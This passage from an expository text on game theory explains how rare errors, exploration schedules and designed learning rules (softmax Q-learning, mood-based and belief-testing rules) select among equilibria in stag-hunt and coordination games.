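In one example, ten hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting stag pays 4 if the hunter's partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 3. Each hunter sees what share of the whole group hunted each animal last period and chooses the animal that would pay more on average if partners hunted in the same proportions. Stag is better if more than three quarters of the group hunted it. All-stag and all-hare are both Nash equilibria, and in each the hunters correctly predict what the others will do.

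Suppose that each hunter independently does the opposite of the best response with probability ε. If everyone has been hunting hare, eight hunters have to switch to stag in the same period before stag becomes the best response. Seven are not enough, because stag would then yield only 2.8 on average. If everyone has been hunting stag, three switches to hare are enough. At ε = 0.01, the chance per period of leaving all-hare is about 4.4×10⁻¹⁵, and the chance of leaving all-stag is about 1.1×10⁻⁴.

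| Exploration rate ε | Average wait before leaving all-stag | Average wait before leaving all-hare | Long-run share of periods in which stag is the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 periods | 2.7 million periods | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 8,800 periods | 2.3×10¹⁴ periods | 4×10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.001 | 8.4 million periods | 2.2×10²² periods | 4×10⁻¹⁶ |

For small ε, the ratio of time spent in all-stag to time spent in all-hare is roughly 0.375·ε⁵. The exponent is five because it takes eight errors to leave all-hare and three to leave all-stag. The ratio goes to zero as ε does, so only all-hare is stochastically stable, even though every hunter would earn more in all-stag.

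Rare errors favour all-hare because hunting hare is safer. Against a partner equally likely to hunt either animal, hunting stag yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 3. In a symmetric game with two actions, the equilibrium whose action is best against such a partner is called risk-dominant. Its basin covers more than half of the possible population shares, so leaving it takes more errors than leaving the other equilibrium. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, reports that rare errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium under a fairly wide range of assumptions about how players adjust.

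*Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes an exception, a model in which the more efficient equilibrium can be stochastically stable, and calls it one of very few. Imitation is one way this can happen. Suppose the ten hunters form random pairs each period, and afterwards everyone copies whoever earned the most. If two hunters in all-hare try stag and happen to be partners, they each earn 4 and everyone copies them. Leaving all-stag now takes five errors, one in every pair, because a single remaining pair of stag hunters would still earn the most. Rare errors therefore select stag here, which shows that the selection depends on how players respond to one another as well as on the payoffs.

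### More than two equilibria

The resistance of a move from one equilibrium to another is the smallest number of errors that can cause it. With two equilibria, it is enough to compare the resistances of the two moves between them. With three or more, the population may reach one equilibrium by way of another, so researchers track these routes with resistance trees, a method developed by Young. A tree for a given equilibrium has one arrow out of every other equilibrium, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to the given one. The equilibrium whose tree has the lowest total resistance, summed over its arrows, is stochastically stable.

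Suppose the ten hunters can also hunt boar, which pays 3.8 if the partner hunts boar and 2.5 otherwise. All-boar is then a third equilibrium. The resistances are as follows.

| From | To all-stag | To all-boar | To all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-stag | – | 4 | 3 |
| All-boar | 8 | – | 7 |
| All-hare | 8 | 4 | – |

For example, the move from all-hare to all-boar takes four errors, because boar yields 3.02 on average if four of the ten hunt it, just above the 3 from hare. The tree with the fewest errors for all-boar goes from stag to hare and from hare to boar, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7. The one for all-hare has arrows from stag and from boar, for a total of 3 + 7 = 10. The one for all-stag goes from hare to boar and from boar to stag, for a total of 4 + 8 = 12.

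Rare errors therefore select all-boar. Adding boar as a third option raises the long-run payoff from 3 to 3.8, even though the payoffs of the original two actions and the way the hunters learn stay the same. Boar succeeds where stag does not because a boar hunter still gets 2.5 when the partner does something else, so fewer hunters need to choose boar before it becomes worthwhile.

### Waiting times and local interaction

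Stochastic stability describes what happens in the long run, which can take many years. Going by the table for ten hunters, a group that hunts once a day and errs 1% of the time takes about 24 years on average to leave all-stag.

The wait grows very fast with the size of the group. With fifty hunters, thirteen have to switch to hare in the same period. At ε = 0.01 the chance of this is about 2.5×10⁻¹⁵, so a group that starts in all-stag would stay there for about a trillion years. All-hare is still the only stochastically stable state, but knowing this is almost no help in predicting what anyone would observe. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) concluded that when a large population's members are all equally likely to meet each other, history largely determines how they play over any realistic period.

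Raising the exploration rate would shorten the wait, but the small-ε limit might then no longer describe the outcome. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) points out that counting the fewest errors is reliable only if ε is far below 1/N, where N is the number of players. Otherwise a typical period has several errors, and many other transitions matter. The next section covers larger rates.

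Ellison also found that errors can determine the outcome much sooner when people interact only with a few neighbours. For example, the fifty hunters could stand in a ring, each responding to what they and their two immediate neighbours did last period. If everyone is hunting stag and one hunter switches to hare by mistake, that hunter and both neighbours see stag in only two cases out of three. Stag is then worth 2.67 on average, less than hare, so all three hunt hare next period. The group of hare hunters then grows by one on each side every period and covers the ring within about 25 periods.

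At ε = 0.01, someone in the ring makes the first mistake after two or three periods on average. The move from stag to hare, which took a trillion years in a fully mixed population of fifty, now takes about a month. The move from hare to stag is much harder. A block of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters shrinks by one at each end every period, so all fifty would have to switch to stag at once, or even more errors would have to occur over several periods. Local interaction thus resolves the objection about waiting times, but in this game it does so because the population reaches the poorer equilibrium sooner.

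Intermediate equilibria can also shorten the wait. If a move needs six errors in the same period, the wait at ε = 0.01 is on the order of 10¹² periods. If the population can first move to an intermediate equilibrium that takes three errors to reach and three to leave, the wait is closer to 10⁶ periods. The six errors no longer have to occur in the same period, because the population stays at the intermediate equilibrium until the second group of three occurs.

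*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) found the kind of difference the local-interaction argument would suggest. In its experiment, people repeatedly played a three-player coordination game in which one equilibrium paid more and the other was risk-dominant. Those in fixed groups quickly coordinated on the equilibrium that paid more, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually coordinated on the risk-dominant one. However, the groups were much smaller than a typical population in the theory, and people in a fixed group may think about how their choices affect the others' next choices, which the hunters in the model never do.

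### When errors are rarer in one equilibrium

The calculations so far assume that people are equally likely to err in every situation. Bergin and Lipman question this, arguing that if errors represent experiments, people have little reason to make them when everyone already earns the highest possible payoff. When everyone hunts hare, by contrast, a hunter might try stag in the hope of starting a move to the better equilibrium.

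Suppose errors have probability ε in all-hare but only ε³ in all-stag. Leaving all-stag takes three simultaneous errors, which have a probability proportional to ε⁹, while leaving all-hare takes eight, which have a probability proportional to ε⁸. Leaving all-stag is therefore rarer when ε is small, so rare errors select all-stag. At ε = 0.01, the population already spends about 97% of its time there. Any exponent above 8/3 has the same effect as ε approaches zero, because three errors in all-stag then become less likely than eight in all-hare.

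Bergin and Lipman's example is a game in which one equilibrium has a payoff of 8 and the other has a payoff of 6. If errors are equally likely at both, a large population ends up at the equilibrium with the lower payoff, because 40% of the players must err to leave the better equilibrium and 60% must err to leave the worse one. The population ends up at the better equilibrium instead if errors there have probability ε raised to a power above 1.5, where ε is the probability of an error at the worse one.

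Their theorem is much more general. For any long-run distribution that is possible without errors, such as one that divides the time equally between all-stag and all-hare, some set of error rates makes the population approach that distribution. These rates differ between states, but all shrink to zero. In the stag hunt, the population divides its time equally if errors in all-stag have a probability of about 0.72·ε^(8/3). Which equilibrium the errors favour therefore depends entirely on assumptions about how error rates vary between states.

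A difference in error rates does not always change which equilibrium rare errors select. If hunters in all-stag always err at one hundredth of the rate in all-hare, rare errors still select all-hare. Leaving all-stag takes three errors, so the lower rate makes leaving a million times less likely, but that fixed factor cannot make up for ε⁵ once ε is small enough. When errors are more common, the factor can be large enough to favour all-stag. If hunters err 10% of the time in all-hare and 0.1% of the time in all-stag, they spend about 76% of their time in all-stag. If they err 1% and 0.01% of the time, the share falls to about 0.004%.

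Bergin and Lipman argue that without a model of why errors happen, there is no reason to prefer equal error rates to the alternatives. Equal rates might be defensible if errors were pure noise, unrelated to what people want. But people may make more mistakes in complicated situations, experiment less in situations they have seen many times, or avoid the more harmful mistakes. Each of these assumptions can favour a different equilibrium.

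People's error rates have to be measured, but designers of learning algorithms can choose them. For example, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, make players explore more when their payoffs are low (see "Exploration rules designed to reach a better equilibrium").

### How human errors might depend on payoffs

People may make an error less often when it would lower their payoff more. In the stag hunt, a hunter in all-stag who switches to hare loses 1, while a hunter in all-hare who switches to stag loses 3. Under softmax exploration at a temperature of 0.25, the first error has a probability of about 1.8% and the second about 0.0006%. This makes all-stag even easier to leave, relative to all-hare, than it would be if both errors were equally likely.

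Alternatively, people may err less when they are already doing well, however much an error would reduce their payoff. Hunters earn 4 in all-stag and 3 in all-hare, so errors would be rarer in all-stag. Bergin and Lipman consider this case, and if the effect is strong enough, it favours all-stag.

A laboratory experiment could measure how often people err at different payoffs, but not which equilibrium survives as errors become very rare. That depends on how quickly each error rate approaches zero, and an experiment can only measure the error rates people actually have. At those rates, it makes more sense to calculate the waiting times directly. If ten hunters erred 4% of the time in both equilibria, they would leave all-stag after about 160 periods on average and all-hare after about 3.6 billion. The two waits would be equal if the error rate stayed at 4% in all-hare but was about 0.013%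 in all-stag, roughly one three-hundredth as high.

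## How raising and lowering the exploration rate changes the outcome

Very rare errors do not change a game's equilibria, and a population moves between them only by chance. Heavier exploration can remove an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, stag is worth hunting only if the partner hunts it more than three quarters of the time. If two hunters explore so much that neither hunts stag that often, the prediction that both will hunt stag is no longer self-fulfilling.

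### Q-learning and its resting points

An agent that uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a running estimate Q of each action's reward. When an action yields reward r, the agent replaces that action's estimate with (1 − α)Q + αr, where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. It then chooses an action by softmax exploration, using the Q estimates as the action values.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study a smooth version of this process, in which agents play many rounds between small changes to their probabilities, so that luck averages out. If two hunters have the same temperature T and the same probability x of hunting stag, x changes at the rate

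x(1 − x)·[(4x − 3) − T·ln(x/(1 − x))].

The term 4x − 3 is how much more stag pays than hare, and it moves the hunters towards the better action. The other term moves them towards choosing at random, and does so more strongly when T is higher. The two terms balance when

x = 1/(1 + exp((3 − 4x)/T)).

A solution of this equation is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995). In such an equilibrium, each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, and expects the other players to do the same. The right-hand side of the equation is a prediction map like the newspaper's. It takes the probability a hunter assigns to the partner hunting stag and gives the probability that the hunter will hunt stag. A quantal response equilibrium is therefore a self-fulfilling prediction about players who explore,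 and exploring more changes the map itself.

### Heating and cooling a stag hunt

At high temperatures the equation has one solution, with x below a half. At low temperatures it has two more, one near all-stag, which is attracting, and a repelling one below it. These two meet and vanish at a critical temperature, where the curve of the prediction map just touches the line on which prediction and outcome are equal. The slope of the map at a solution is 4x(1 − x)/T, and at the point of contact it must be 1, so T = 4x(1 − x). Substituting this into the equation gives

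4x − 3 = 4x(1 − x)·ln(x/(1 − x)).

The only solution is x ≈ 0.925, so the critical temperature is about 0.279. Suppose a pair that usually hunts stag slowly raises its temperature from 0.1 to 10 and then lowers it again.

| Temperature | Chance of hunting stag while heating | Chance of hunting stag while cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 99.2% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.25 | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
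| 0.27 | 95.3% | 0.0015% |
| 0.29 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 47.2% | 47.2% |

At a temperature of 0.27, each hunter still earns about 3.77 on average. At 0.29, they almost always hunt hare and earn 3, and they keep hunting hare when the temperature returns to 0.1. Raising the temperature further, however high, only brings the chance of hunting stag up to a half, and stag isn't worthwhile until that chance reaches three quarters.

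The temperature has to stay high until the chance of stag falls below about 83%, where the repelling solution lies. If the temperature returns to 0.2 before then, the pair goes back to stag.

If the hunters still held their original expectation of stag after cooling, it would be accurate again, like the newspaper's forecast of 0.9. It would have been false only while the temperature was above 0.279, because the hunters were then too unreliable to make it true.

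### Two shapes of the equilibrium surface

Catastrophe theory is the mathematics of how small, smooth changes to a system can cause sudden jumps. Leonardos and Piliouras apply it to coordination games with two players and two actions by plotting every quantal response equilibrium against the two players' temperatures. These equilibria form a folded surface. At the edge of a fold, an attracting and a repelling equilibrium merge and vanish, and players who were at the attracting one jump to another part of the surface.

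If both players would choose the same action against a partner who acts at random, the surface consists of two separate pieces. In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter chooses stag more than half the time only if the partner does so more than three quarters of the time, so no equilibrium connects the pieces. Enough exploration by either player then leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, wherever the players started. If one hunter explores while the other almost always takes the better action, the explorer's temperature must exceed 1/ln 3, or about 0.91, before the other switches from stag to hare.

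If the players would choose different actions against a partner who chooses at random, the surface is connected and the end state is harder to predict. One of Leonardos and Piliouras's examples can be read as two friends choosing where to meet. If both go to the café, the first friend gets 1.5 and the second gets 1. If both go to the park, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0.

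Suppose the friends usually meet at the café and only the first friend explores. Once that friend's temperature rises above about 2.2, the chance of finding them at the café falls below two thirds, and the second friend does better to go to the park. The first friend follows when their temperature is lowered again. If only the second friend explores, the café remains their usual meeting place, because the first friend prefers it as long as the second turns up there more than 40% of the time. If they had started in the park, enough exploration by the second friend (a temperature above about 4.9) would have moved them to the café. In each of these cases, the friend who explores ends up at the other's favourite place.

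The outcome also depends on when each friend stops exploring. If both have been choosing almost at random, the one who stops first goes to their own favourite place, which gives the other a reason to join them. In Leonardos and Piliouras's simulations of this game, changing only one agent's exploration schedule changed which equilibrium the pair reached.

### How much exploration can gain or lose

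Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that temporary exploration can multiply or divide the players' eventual payoffs by any factor. Suppose two players get 200 each if both choose the first action and 2 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 199. Temporary exploration moves players who start at 200 each to 2 each. With a payoff of 1.5 in place of the 0, it moves players who start at 2 each to 200 each.

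The two effects differ so much because each player compares only their own two actions. In the first game, a player who switches alone loses 1 at the good equilibrium and 2 at the bad one. The difference of 198 between the equilibria doesn't affect anyone's choice, because no player can obtain it by switching alone.

With more actions, the amount of exploration affects where the players end up. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated two agents with ten actions each from a hundred starting points, using a cyclical schedule in which the temperature starts low, rises and then falls to zero. The game had a potential, a function that increases whenever a player gains by changing only their own action, with a maximum of 10. When both agents explored heavily, every run ended at the maximum. When one of them explored less, every run ended at 9.56, including those that had started close to the maximum.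 In both cases, exploration erased the effect of the starting point.

### Cooling from complete randomness

An explore-then-exploit schedule starts with a high exploration rate and lowers it to zero. If the rate falls slowly and the players meet no folds, they follow a path of quantal response equilibria that begins with everyone choosing at random. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium, called the limiting logit equilibrium. In the stag hunt, everyone hunts hare in this equilibrium, which is also the one that very rare errors select.

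*Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows that the limiting logit equilibrium is not always risk-dominant. When the players' payoffs differ, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the players' losses from switching alone is larger. For the two friends, this product is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 at the café and 1 × 2 = 2 in the park, so the park is risk-dominant. If both friends' temperatures stay equal as they fall, the friends end up in the park.

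If the first friend's payoffs are multiplied by 20, to 30 at the café and 20 in the park, the products become 30 and 40. The park is still risk-dominant, but the path now leads to the café. Larger stakes affect softmax choices in the same way as a lower temperature, so the first friend settles on the café while the second is still choosing almost at random, and the second then follows. Selection by cooling therefore depends on the relative size of the players' payoffs, which has no effect on the Nash equilibria.

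The path can also bend back, so that following it requires raising the temperature again for a while. Gambit, a software package for computing equilibria, therefore measures its steps along the path instead of in precision, the inverse of temperature. Real learners cannot follow the path around such a bend, because the equilibria on the returning stretch repel them. They jump to another equilibrium instead, so lowering the temperature may not lead them to the equilibrium that a computer finds by tracing the path.

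Exploration can create equilibria as well as remove them. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations* finds games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, that have one Nash equilibrium but several logit equilibria at intermediate temperatures. It also proves that the only catastrophes on this surface are folds and the cusps where folds meet.

### Competitive games

Players reinforce one another's expectations in coordination games, but tend not to when one player's gain is another's loss. Exploration has a much more predictable effect in these competitive games. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) study networks in which each player plays against its neighbours and the players' payoffs, suitably weighted, add up to zero. They prove that if every player has a positive temperature, there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium,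 and the smooth version of Q-learning converges to it whenever all actions start with positive probability.

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the players' current probabilities are from the equilibrium. If all players have temperature T, this divergence shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Tt), where t is time. The guaranteed rate is ten times slower at a temperature of 0.1 than at 1, and at zero the proof no longer guarantees convergence. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a version of matching pennies in which two players who did not explore circled the Nash equilibrium without reaching it.

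Another simulation had seven players in a row. Each wanted to match the next player and differ from the previous one, and the game had infinitely many Nash equilibria. Without exploration, the odd-numbered players settled on the same action in all 100 runs, but the even-numbered ones ended with different probabilities each time. When only the first three players explored, the fourth and sixth still did not settle on a single outcome. When all seven explored, every run reached the same equilibrium.

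Leonardos and colleagues propose to select a Nash equilibrium by lowering all the temperatures slowly enough for play to adjust. Their theorem covers each positive temperature along the way, but they show only in simulations that this procedure selects one particular equilibrium as exploration approaches zero.

### How much exploration a network needs

Enough exploration also produces a single equilibrium in other network games. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) gives several sufficient conditions. One is that each player's temperature exceeds the player's number of neighbours multiplied by the most that one neighbour can change the payoff of any of the player's actions by switching actions.

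Suppose hunters play the stag hunt with all their neighbours at once, choose one action for all these games, and add up the payoffs. A stag hunter loses 4 when a neighbour switches from stag to hare, so the condition holds only when the temperature is above 4 per neighbour, but about 0.28 per neighbour is enough.

| Fifty hunters | Neighbours each | Temperature that guarantees one equilibrium | Temperature actually needed |
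|---|---|---|---|
| In a ring | 2 | 8 | 0.56 |
| All connected | 49 | 196 | 13.7 |

The condition thus requires a far higher temperature than this game needs, but it correctly describes the effect of the network. Hunters with more neighbours have more at stake in each choice, so they need a higher temperature to behave equally randomly. In a ring, the required temperature stays the same however many hunters join, while in a fully connected group it rises with every new member. Hussain and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of games in which learning may never settle if the temperature is too low.

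*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to random networks, where convergence depends mainly on the average number of neighbours. In its simulations, Q-learning converged with 200 agents at low temperatures as long as each agent had few neighbours. Earlier work, in which every agent's payoff depended on all the others, had reported failures to converge with as few as five agents.

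A single equilibrium is easy to reach but may be of little use if the players still act almost at random. In the two-player stag hunt, a hunter who stopped exploring would gain about 0.16 per round at a temperature of 1 and 0.52 at a temperature of 10. Hussain and colleagues start with high temperatures and repeatedly lower the temperature of whichever player has the most to gain by deviating, until learning no longer settles. Across 500 random games with 15 players in a ring, this generally brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium. The method needs a central coordinator who can see every player's probabilities and set their temperatures.

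People may run into a similar limit without a coordinator. Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, assumes that experience makes players more accurate. In some games, however, play no longer settles down once players become accurate enough. Compte calls the lowest accuracy at which this happens a barrier to learning. Players who stop there keep making errors, and their long-run behaviour may be some way from any Nash equilibrium.

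### Temporary exploration as a tool

A system shows hysteresis if a temporary change to its conditions has a lasting effect. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) suggests using taxes to produce hysteresis. A flat tax shrinks the differences between payoffs, which has the same effect on softmax choices as a higher temperature. For stag hunters at a temperature of 0.2, a 30% tax on everything they catch raises the effective temperature to 0.286. They would switch to hunting hare and continue to do so after the tax was abolished.

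In other games, the lasting effect is an improvement. Wolpert and colleagues describe how a government could gradually impose taxes and then remove them, leaving both players better off after every small step. Under other tax schedules, one player loses at first and might demand compensation, which both players could repay at the end. These results assume that people choose more randomly when a tax lowers their stakes, and that taxes change slowly enough for behaviour to adjust.

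Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, work out when such a scheme can reach the best equilibrium of a game with two players and two actions. In their example, the players get 10 and 2 if both take the first action, 5 and 4 if both take the second, and nothing otherwise. The players start near the second equilibrium, with temperatures of 1 and 2. Raising the first player's temperature to 5 and then returning it to 1 leaves that player choosing the first action 99.7% of the time. If both players then lower their temperatures to zero, their total payoff is 12 instead of 9. But the second player gets 2 instead of 4, so both players would benefit only with a side payment.

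When the players prefer different equilibria, a designer can choose which one they reach by cooling the players in the right order. For the two friends, the designer heats the first friend past the critical temperature, cools that friend, and then cools the second. The outcome depends on the second friend's temperature while the first is being heated and cooled. Yang and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 1.23. If the designer holds the second friend above it, the pair ends up at the café; if below, they end up in the park.

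Permanent exploration can produce a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, both Nash equilibria have a total payoff of about 1, although 2 is possible. The second player gains only slightly by choosing the action that lowers the first player's payoff by almost 1. If the second player chooses at random, they take the harmful action only half the time, and the total rises to about 1.5. This gain disappears if the second player stops exploring.

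Exploration also carries a risk for players who are already at a good equilibrium. Wolpert and colleagues warn that near the edge of a fold, a small disturbance can cause a jump that restoring the old conditions will not reverse. They suggest that a society may do well to stay away from such edges, even if it must give something up to do so. Stag hunters at a temperature of 0.27 are near such an edge, since a rise of 0.01 would end their cooperation.

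No schedule of temperatures can get hunters who already hunt hare to choose stag most of the time. The stag hunt falls under the one exception in Yang and colleagues' theorem. When both hunters choose stag at most half the time, hare gives the higher payoff and exploration only pulls their choices towards an even split, so neither hunter's chance of choosing stag can rise above a half.

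## Exploration rules designed to reach a better equilibrium

Under the right conditions, at least two approaches can move two hare hunters to stag, which changing the temperature cannot do. One makes players explore more when they are doing badly, and the other makes them favour actions that might turn out well. But a rule that helps hunters reach stag may also help competing firms reach high prices.

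### Content and discontent players

Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, introduce a rule based on moods using the example of commuters, who affect one another's travel times without knowing who the others are or which routes they take. A content commuter occasionally tries a new route. If the usual route gets slower for several days in a row, the commuter becomes discontent and tries routes at random until one seems good enough.

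In the formal version, a content player repeats the same action and experiments with probability ε. If the new action gives a higher payoff, the player may adopt it, and is more likely to do so when the gain is large. If the player's payoff falls for two rounds in a row for reasons other than their own experiments, they become discontent and choose at random every round. A discontent player who gets a payoff u settles on the current action with probability ε^F(u), where F is smaller for higher payoffs, so good payoffs are more likely to end the search. Game theorists call such a rule completely uncoupled because players need to know only their own past actions and payoffs. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) describes a family of algorithms that use moods in this way.

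In one of Pradelski and Young's examples, two players get 50 each if both choose B and 40 each if both choose A. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 30 and the one who chose B gets 10. Against a partner equally likely to choose either action, A yields 35 on average and B yields 30. A is therefore risk-dominant, and equally rare errors would select it, but under the mood rule only B is stochastically stable.

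This happens because, when both players are discontent, they are more likely to settle on B than on A. With the functions in this example, the probability is of order ε^0.10 for B and ε^0.12 for A. The probability of leaving is of the same order at both equilibria, ε² per round, since a player has to experiment twice in a row to make the other discontent. In general, the rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, provided that the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and that the players' payoffs are sufficiently connected.

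B has only a tiny advantage unless ε is extremely small. At ε = 0.01, ε^0.10 is only about 10% larger than ε^0.12, and it is ten times as large only at ε = 10⁻⁵⁰. With the steepest linear F that Pradelski and Young's conditions allow for this game, a tenfold advantage would require an ε of about 10⁻⁸, but the players would then stay at each equilibrium for something like 10¹⁶ rounds. Pradelski and Young acknowledge that selection takes very long when ε is close to zero. They leave open whether more frequent experiments could bring players to good outcomes quickly.

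### Good outcomes that are not equilibria

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, use a simpler rule to maximise the players' total payoff, whether or not the result is an equilibrium. They have wind farms in mind, where each turbine affects the wind reaching the others and engineers want to maximise total power without an accurate model of these effects.

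In this rule, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a small positive number. A content player experiments with probability ξ^c, where c is at least the number of players. If the player's action or payoff changes for any reason, they accept the new payoff u with probability ξ^(1−u) and otherwise become discontent. A discontent player chooses an action at random and settles with the same probability, ξ^(1−u). Payoffs therefore affect how readily players settle, but not how often content players experiment.

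Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 1/2 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2/3 and the other gets 0. One experiment is enough to make both players discontent, whatever they were doing before. The probability that they then settle on mutual cooperation is of order ξ, compared with ξ^(4/3) for each of the other three outcomes. The rule therefore selects mutual cooperation as ξ approaches zero.

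Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player would gain 1/6 by defecting while the other cooperated. Under this rule the gain doesn't last, because the other player's payoff falls to 0. That player almost certainly becomes discontent and starts choosing at random, which soon changes the defector's payoff too. Cooperation survives because the players follow the rule instead of choosing the best response to what they expect.

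The rule becomes very slow with many players, because c has to grow with their number. With 20 turbines and ξ at 0.1, a content turbine experiments about once in 10²⁰ rounds.

Both theorems also require that any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside the group. The stag hunt breaks this condition, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. Marden and colleagues' rule selects all-hare for two hunters with the payoffs used so far (divided by 5 to fit the scale). When both hunt hare and one becomes discontent, the other's payoff stays the same, and the discontent hunter usually settles on hare again. But a single experiment makes both hunters discontent when both hunt stag.

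A small change to the game reverses this result. Suppose a hare hunter faces less competition when their partner hunts stag, and gets 3.2 instead of 3. Each hunter's choice then always affects the other's payoff, so the theorem applies and the rule selects all-stag.

### Resampling beliefs that have passed a test

Yang and Wu make the exploration rate depend on payoffs, so that good outcomes last longer. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends this rule to games in which conditions change over time and players see only noisy signals of what others do. Players learn in epochs of many rounds, and each epoch has four steps.

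1. Each player has a belief about how the others will act, and plays a softmax best response to it throughout the epoch.
2. At the end of the epoch, each player decides at random whether to test this belief against what they observed.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), and otherwise keeps it. V is the payoff the player expects over time, and f is an increasing function with positive values.
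4. Players with new beliefs switch to the best response to them.

A player who expects more is less likely to discard a belief that passed, because ξ is below 1 and a larger exponent makes the probability smaller.

If everyone's beliefs keep passing their tests, the beliefs are approximately correct and the players are at an approximate Nash equilibrium. When the tests are accurate, the players leave this state only through exploration, and it is enough for one player to explore. That player may draw a belief whose best response surprises all the others. The others' beliefs then fail their tests, everyone draws new beliefs, and the players can end up at any equilibrium.

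The player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to explore, so the players leave an equilibrium with a probability of order ξ raised to that value. They stay longest in the equilibria where the lowest f(V) is highest. Wang and Wu prove that only these equilibria are stochastically stable. If f is the same for everyone, the rule selects the equilibrium that is best for its worst-off player.

Yang and Wu apply this to two hunters with f(V) = V. Each expects a payoff per round of 4 in all-stag and 3 in all-hare. At ξ = 0.1, a hunter whose belief has passed a test still discards it with probability 1 in 10,000 in all-stag and 1 in 1,000 in all-hare. If the hunters are about equally likely to reach either equilibrium after a breakdown, they spend roughly ten times as long in all-stag as in all-hare, and at ξ = 0.01 roughly a hundred times as long. Bergin and Lipman showed that error rates which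 differ between states can favour almost any outcome, and under Yang and Wu's rule they favour good ones.

Yang and Wu's rule also removes the effect of intermediate equilibria. Under equally rare errors, adding boar to the hunters' options made all-boar the selected equilibrium, because it was relatively easy to reach. Under Yang and Wu's rule, the resistance to a move depends only on the equilibrium the players are leaving. It is 4 for all-stag, 3.8 for all-boar and 3 for all-hare. The tree for an equilibrium includes the resistance to leaving each of the others, so the totals are 6.8 for all-stag, 7 for all-boar and 7.8 for all-hare. The rule selects all-stag because its total is the lowest.

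### Whose payoff the rule raises

Players can use different functions f, and the choice of functions can favour one player. In the earlier example, two friends get 1.5 and 1 if they meet at the café, and 1 and 2 if they meet in the park. With f(V) = V for both, the lowest value is 1 in either place, so the rule does not choose between them. If the second friend uses f(V) = V − 0.1, the lowest value falls to 0.9 at the café but remains 1 in the park. The rule then selects the park, which the second friend prefers. Yang and Wu give a similar example with an opera and a football match.

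Under Yang and Wu's rule, the friend who explores more gets their own favourite place, whereas a friend who alone had a high temperature ended up at the other's favourite. The high temperature made that friend unreliable everywhere, so the other chose the meeting place. With Yang and Wu's rule, the second friend explores more often at the café than in the park, which makes the café harder to sustain. The first friend could respond by subtracting 0.2, which would make the café the selected place again. If each keeps responding in this way, both explore more and their meetings break down more often.

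Yang and Wu also show that if one player's transformed value is always the lowest, the rule maximises that player's payoff among the equilibria, regardless of the others' payoffs.

Even with the same function for everyone, designers have to decide what counts as better. In the earlier game, two players get 10 and 2 at one equilibrium and 5 and 4 at the other. Pradelski and Young's rule selects the first because the total is higher, while Yang and Wu's rule selects the second because the worse-off player gets 4 instead of 2. Both rules compare different players' payoffs, so measuring one player's payoffs in larger units can change which equilibrium they select.

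### How long belief testing takes

Yang and Wu's tests have to be so accurate that false alarms are rarer than exploration. Suppose that, for the two hunters at ξ = 0.1, a test must detect any belief whose distance from the truth exceeds the tolerance by 0.1. An epoch then needs about 8,600 rounds by Yang and Wu's formula. Even if both hunters test in nearly every epoch, they first explore after about 4 million rounds in all-hare and 40 million in all-stag.

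Larger groups also have more beliefs to search through. With ten hunters, a player who considers eleven possible probabilities of stag for each of the nine others draws from about 2.4 billion combinations of beliefs. Wang and Wu name this growth as a limit on their method. The method also requires players to know how their own payoffs depend on everyone's actions, and to begin and end their epochs together. The mood rules have neither requirement and don't involve a search through beliefs.

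### Optimistic exploration

An optimistic learner favors actions that might yield high rewards, even if they have not done so yet. Kumar and Becker (1982) applied this idea to a single decision-maker in *A New Family of Optimal Adaptive Controllers for Markov Chains*. An adaptive controller has to act without an exact model of the system it controls. If it repeatedly picks the model that best fits the data and acts optimally for that model, it might settle on a false model that its actions never test.

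The shop owner who charged 3.33 had this problem, because the owner's false model of demand correctly predicted average sales at that price. The best achievable revenue is about 22.2 under the false model and 25 under the true one. Kumar and Becker's method gives a bonus to models that predict higher achievable rewards, so the owner would come to favour the true model and raise the price to 5. Sales at that price would average 5 units instead of the 3.33 units the false model predicts, so the owner would eventually stop believing the false model.

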